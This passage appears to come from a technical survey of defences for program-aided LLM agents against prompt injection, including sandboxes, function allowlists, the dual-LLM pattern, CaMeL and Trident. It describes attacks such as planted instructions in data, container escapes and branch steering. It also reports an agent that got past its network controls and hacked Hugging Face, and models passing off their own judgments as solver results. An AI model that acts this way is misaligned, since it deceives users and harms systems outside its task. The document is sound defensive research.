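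The guarantee also assumes that the formula is faithful. In the expense example, the application would receive the verdict "unsatisfiable" and print that nobody can approve their own expenses. The enforcer would accurately report the attacker's answer, and the user would have more reason to trust it because no model wrote it.

The rule ρ needs protection too. When the formula describes a violation, "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds, but the verdict means something else when the formula describes the property itself. If an application always handles the same kind of question, a developer can fix the interpretation in code. If a model formalizes any question a user types, it may also choose whether the formula describes the property or a violation, so a hijacked model could reverse the answer by mislabeling the formula. Huang and Deng rule this out by assuming that both φ and ρ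 are faithful to the question.

There is also a reason to let the model decide the final answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests on contracts, all five models agreed with the human labels more often when they judged their own formulas than when Z3 did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% by its own judgment and 74.5% with the solver. Since Z3 follows a formula exactly, a model that ignores part of a bad translation can reach a better answer. But the models also presented informal judgments as if they came from the solver. In 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, they gave a definite conclusion where running Z3 gave "neither" (the highest figure falls to 28.6% without invalid inputs). An application can keep some of the benefit by showing the solver's answer unchanged and letting the model flag a disagreement, so that a person can check the formula.

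## Limiting what the model can set in motion

An application that computes its reported answer in ordinary code may still run a hostile program in the process. Code validators are meant to catch such programs before they run, but PALChain's record shows how easily they miss one. Other designs assume that a hijacked model will sometimes write something harmful, and limit the consequences.

An outsider can use a tool to perform at most the operations that are both in L, the set its language can express, and in A, the set its process has permission to perform. A developer can shrink A by isolating the process, or L by giving the model fewer functions to call. A developer can also control whose text the model reads before it writes the program, as the CaMeL system does.

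### Containers and small virtual machines

Programs rely on the operating system's kernel, the core software that opens files and sends network traffic for them. (It has no relation to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Sandboxes differ mainly in whether untrusted code shares this kernel with the host, the machine that runs the application. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, sorts them roughly as follows:

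| Isolation | What the untrusted code gets | What a hostile program must break to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The host's kernel, which refuses requests that a policy forbids | A gap in the policy or a flaw in the kernel |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and the network, on the host's kernel | A flaw in the kernel or the container software |
| Language runtime, such as WebAssembly | Only the operations that the runtime offers | A flaw in the runtime |
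| Small virtual machine (microVM) | A minimal kernel of its own, on simulated hardware | A flaw in the software that simulates the hardware |

Containers isolate code less well than microVMs because code in a container can reach the host's whole kernel. Amazon's cloud service therefore runs customers' programs in microVMs. Prasakis doesn't claim that microVMs are safer than every kind of restricted process, since that depends on the attack.

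Code does sometimes escape from containers. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed the details of CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc, the software that many agent sandboxes use to start containers. The flaw, since fixed by runc's developers, left open a reference to a directory on the host, through which a specially built container could reach the host's files. Rashidi also reviews a benchmark in which containers are given known weaknesses, including simple configuration mistakes, and reports that capable models can find and exploit them. A hijacked model may therefore look for a way out without further help from the attacker.

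### Why files and network access matter more

What a developer makes available inside a sandbox usually matters more than how strong the sandbox is. Suppose a developer runs Python in a microVM but shares the user's home directory with it and leaves the network open. A hostile program can then read saved passwords and send them to a stranger without breaking out of the microVM. A weaker sandbox with one file and no network would be safer.

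For this reason, Prasakis separates the sandbox's boundary with the host from its boundary with the network. The host boundary protects the user's machine from malware and file deletion. The network boundary protects the data inside the sandbox, and protects other people's computers from the agent. To illustrate the danger to other people's computers, Prasakis cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get past its network controls and inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

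Data can also leave through the answer on the user's screen. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, points out that an answer may contain an image whose web address includes private data. The user's browser sends the data when it loads the image, even if the sandbox has no network access. Willison recommends displaying only links and images whose addresses match an approved list.

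The limits also have to apply at the right time. In versions of the coding agent Claude Code before 1.0.111, code from an untrusted project could run before the user had said whether to trust the project. Permissions can last too long, too. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent permissions for each subtask and withdraws them when the subtask ends, so that a later injection can't use them.

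### The cost of a sandbox

Isolation can be fast enough for everyday use. One system in Rashidi's review added less than 30% to the running time of most queries, and another saves and restores a sandbox's state in a few milliseconds. The bigger drawback is inconvenience. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. They mentioned trouble with setup and with sharing files. Prasakis recruited many of them through personal contacts and a university course, so the figure is only rough.

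The complaint about file sharing is hard to satisfy, because a hostile program can also access every shared file. A review of 290 reports of agent misuse, which Rashidi summarizes, found that users often had to choose between giving unrestricted access to their files and handling constant requests for approval. A calculation on one table requires neither, but a coding agent that installs libraries, runs tests and edits a large project needs far more access, and restricting that access will break some legitimate work.

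Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation with finer-grained permission systems on a shared benchmark. A developer with limited time therefore has little evidence on whether a stronger sandbox or a shorter list of functions would help more.

### A function that bypassed the sandbox

Models can often call functions that run outside the sandbox, and carelessly adding one such function can defeat the sandbox. This happened in CVE-2026-25592, the second Semantic Kernel flaw that Microsoft disclosed.

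Semantic Kernel includes a plugin that runs model-written Python in isolated cloud sessions, each with its own file system. Developers move files in and out of these sessions with transfer functions that run on the host. In the .NET version, the download function was accidentally labeled as a tool the model could call. The model could choose where on the host to save a file, and no code checked the location, so anyone who hijacked the model could write files to the host. The upload functions in the Python and .NET versions accepted any path on the host, so private files could end up in a cloud session.

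The cloud session itself had no flaw. A function with the host's authority took its file name from an untrusted source, much as the compiler at Tymshare did.

Microsoft's main repair was to remove the label, so that only the developer's own code can call the download function. It also added a check that converts the path in those calls to its full form and compares it with a list of permitted directories. It added a similar check for uploads, which developers have to turn on. The repaired .NET package is version 1.71.0.

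Allowing the model to call only listed functions is a better repair than PALChain's growing blocklist. Removing a function from the list takes away an operation, so nobody has to recognize its misuse. An allowlist also works well for file paths, because software can reduce different spellings of a path to one standard form, which it can't do for Python programs.

A short list of functions doesn't prevent misuse of the functions on it. *Trident* (2026), which describes an agent system of the same name, gives the example of a payment function with a limit per payment. A hijacked model could make several payments that are each below the limit but together exceed it. Trident's rules therefore depend on earlier calls, and a rule that permits one payment expires once the agent has made it. The drawback is that someone has to anticipate what users will need. A short list also achieves little if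 one of its functions is a general Python interpreter, as in CP-Agent.

### Two models and a controller

Isolation and short function lists restrict a hijacked model but do nothing to prevent the hijacking. Willison's 2023 post proposes dividing the work so that planted text never reaches the model that chooses the operations. The design has three parts:

- A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools.
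- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.
- A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes values between the models.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and reports that it is ready. Finally, the privileged model sends a command to display `$VAR2`. It refers to the email and the summary by name and never receives the text of either. The controller passes it an answer from the quarantined model only if the answer comes from a fixed list, such as a list of categories, so that the controller can check it first.

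Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake can let untrusted text through. It also relies on the user being honest and not pasting in hostile text.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes this design among its six patterns. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

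| Pattern | How it works | What an outsider's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a simple value | Get its own document misclassified |
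| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Change a value that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before reading any data | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, but not the reply |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that the patterns limit an agent to certain kinds of task. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

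### How CaMeL tracks where values came from

Willison's pattern protects the choice of operations but not the data passed to them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker.

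Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this gap in 2025 and built CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
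2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from an outside source.
3. The program passes the email to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address. The address inherits the email's tag.
4. Before the program sends the reminder, a policy inspects the recipient's tag. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the message.

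*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag on each value. Source tags record where the value came from, and reader tags record who may see it. The permitted readers of a private calendar event, for instance, depend on the user and the people invited. A policy is a small Python function that checks a tool call and these tags, then allows or denies the call.

CaMeL is also a program-aided system, but unlike PAL's model, its privileged model finishes writing the program before anything reads the untrusted data. The argument about hijacked models depends on an outsider's text being able to change the program. In CaMeL, that is possible only when the outsider is the user, so CaMeL wouldn't protect the BSI's public calculator.

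*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models agents like CaMeL mathematically and finds that changing untrusted data can't affect any value that the system labels as trusted. A second formal study, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), covers a case outside that guarantee. Injected instructions that call no tool can still overwrite a variable that the plan later sends, so the program can deliver false information even though its steps are fixed.

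### What CaMeL costs in use

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" it. Later re-runs by other researchers, including one in *SecureClaw* (2026), agree about the attacks but not about the tasks:

| Re-run of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
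|---|---|---|
| *Trident*, GPT-4.1 | 42.3% | 0% |
| *Trident*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.4% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw*, adapted version of CaMeL | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | Not tested |

Without a defense, GPT-4.1 completed 82.5% of the tasks in the Trident comparison and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.6%, so CaMeL roughly halved the number of completed tasks. It also nearly tripled the price of a run with GPT-4.1, from $0.012 to $0.034.

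CaMeL's benefit depends on the model. Attacks succeeded in 34.1% of runs against the undefended GPT-4.1, and CaMeL stopped them all. The undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack, so CaMeL had nothing to stop. CaMeL could still help such models, because harder attacks in the same study succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12.9% of runs. It also protects the program whether or not a model recognizes an attack.

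Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own extension, CaMeLoT, without any injections, which gives some idea of where the losses come from. In 22 of the 97 tasks, the model's program didn't do what the user wanted under either system. In another 17, both systems blocked the program for violating a security policy. Better models should reduce the first problem, but the second is harder because a policy can't distinguish an honest request to message an address in a chat from an attack that planted the address.

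Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. If they are strict, the user gets many approval requests and may start agreeing to all of them. Willison considers this a serious weakness, although he calls CaMeL the first credible defense he has seen that doesn't simply add more AI.

CaMeLoT checks the complete program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a diagram of possible states, and software called a model checker explores every path through the diagram to test it against rules about the order of actions. For example, an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the security team has approved. CaMeL checks one call at a time and has no natural way to express such a rule. If the approval is missing, CaMeLoT detects this before the first step and prompts the language model to correct the program. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of the 28 AgentDojo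 policies attempted. Most of the rest depend on facts that only become available later, such as who can read a shared file.

Another 2026 project, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, extends CaMeL to multi-agent systems, where one agent can read an injection and pass it to another in a message.

### The expense table under each limit

As before, the expense table lists $84 for a train, $310 for a hotel and $26 for a taxi, and the taxi's description contains a planted instruction. The following table applies each limit separately:

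| What the developer limits | Setup | What the instruction can't cause | A wrong total that is still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's authority | A sandbox with a read-only copy of the table and no network access | Reading payroll files or sending data from the sandbox | $110, if the program leaves out the hotel |
| The model's functions | One function, which adds up either all expenses or one category | Any operation except addition | $310, if the model selects only hotels |
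| Influence over the program | A program that the model writes from the user's request alone | Any change to the program | $654, if the outsider enters $260 for the taxi |

With CaMeL, the program might be no more than this:

```
rows = read_table("expenses")
total = sum(row.amount for row in rows)
show(total)
```

The planted instruction has no effect on this program, so the total is $420 unless the outsider also falsifies the amount. If the receipts were photographs, the program would need a quarantined model to read each amount, and the instruction could cause that model to return 260.

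The tags don't correct a false amount, but they record that the total depends on it:

sources(total) = sources(train) ∪ sources(hotel) ∪ sources(taxi)

Because the taxi supplier is an untrusted source, the whole total is untrusted. A sensible policy might let the application display it but require a person's approval before reimbursing anyone. The developer can also limit the error. If the program rejects taxi fares below zero or above $100, the total must be between $394 and $494.

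Using all three limits prevents the first two wrong totals in the table but not the third. To catch a false taxi fare, someone has to compare it with a source that the outsider doesn't control, such as a card statement.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

In CaMeL, the model writes its program before reading any untrusted text, so it can't write a complete program for some tasks that depend on what the text says. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of debugging, where nobody can know beforehand which files and logs a programmer will need to read. Even without an attacker, a missing library or an outdated interface can break a fixed plan.

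AgentDojo hardly tests this. Xiang and colleagues cite a count in which only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, and *Trident* cites a broader count of 20 tasks that depend on the data. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more dynamic tasks, undefended GPT-4o completed about half the tasks under attack, and every defense built on it completed far fewer.

Trident's developers built a benchmark called ReplanInject to test this problem. In 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on untrusted content. Without any attacks, CaMeL completed only 7.4% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Planning was only part of the difficulty. In 574 of the 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, CaMeL's policies refused a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract a value. More permissive policies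 might have let some of those runs succeed, but they would also have let attackers do more.

One response is to plan for more possibilities. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a computer screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. Its programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues conclude that many tasks depend less on the data than they seem to.

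Their results support this only in part. They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of the strongest undefended agent, but this counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On the first attempt, the figure was 28%. An attacker can also exploit the program's branches. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent down a branch the planner had written for real notices, and make it click on a malicious link. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and the additional checks they tried didn't reliably stop it. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) adds that fixed programs have so far mostly suited small sets of tools with predictable effects, and the effects of clicks on arbitrary websites aren't predictable.

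Trident instead lets the plan change, but measures how much untrusted text can influence it. The planner never reads the text. It sends questions to a second model, which has no permissions and must choose from a fixed set of answers. A third model writes the security rules using only trusted information, and ordinary software checks the output of all three.

Suppose the user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email. The planner might ask whether the email contains an invoice, which has two possible answers, and which of three approved vendors sent it. The cost of each answer in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, so these cost 1 and about 1.58 bits. An attacker who controls both answers can choose between at most 2 × 3 = 6 courses of action. In general, if β is the budget for answers and σ the budget for signals that a step succeeded or failed, and everything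 else stays the same, the attacker can choose between at most

2^(β+σ)

courses of action. Trident's developers checked the proof in Lean. The email can't supply a new bank account, because the payment rule accepts only accounts from the company's own vendor records.

Under attack, Trident completed 54.2% to 74.2% of ReplanInject tasks, depending on the model. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. Users received about one approval request per run, which seems bearable for occasional tasks.

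The budgets provided less protection than the mathematics suggests. The researchers set them too high to stop any run, and a typical run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for signals. Those 24 bits would allow more than 16 million courses of action, including some very bad ones. The protection in these tests came from the rules, the user's approval and keeping the text away from the planner. Trident also had trouble with tasks in which the text determined which actions to take, completing only 22.0% to 41.4% of them under attack.

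Letting a model revise its own rules after reading untrusted text is riskier. Progent, another defense in the comparison, does this, and between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded when the user approved every change. Xiang and colleagues also want plans and policies to change during a task, but they would show only narrow, structured information to the model that judges the changes.

The objection is therefore strong for general-purpose agents but much weaker for most program-aided reasoning. A program that adds up expenses or schedules shifts can usually treat names and descriptions as data, so the model can write the program without reading them. If the program fails and the model has to try again, the developer has to be careful about what the model is shown. An error message can quote the cell that caused the problem, including any instruction planted there. Trident reports to its planner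 only that a step failed, which is safer but makes the mistake harder to correct.

Some requests give an outsider control of the agent by design. If a user tells an agent to do whatever an email says, no rule can always separate the sender's legitimate instructions from an attacker's. Debugging a stranger's project is almost as difficult, because the agent has to read all of the code and its logs. For such work, the developer has to rely mainly on limiting what the agent can do, by running it in a sandbox that contains the project but no passwords or other private files, and that can reach only the servers the work requires.
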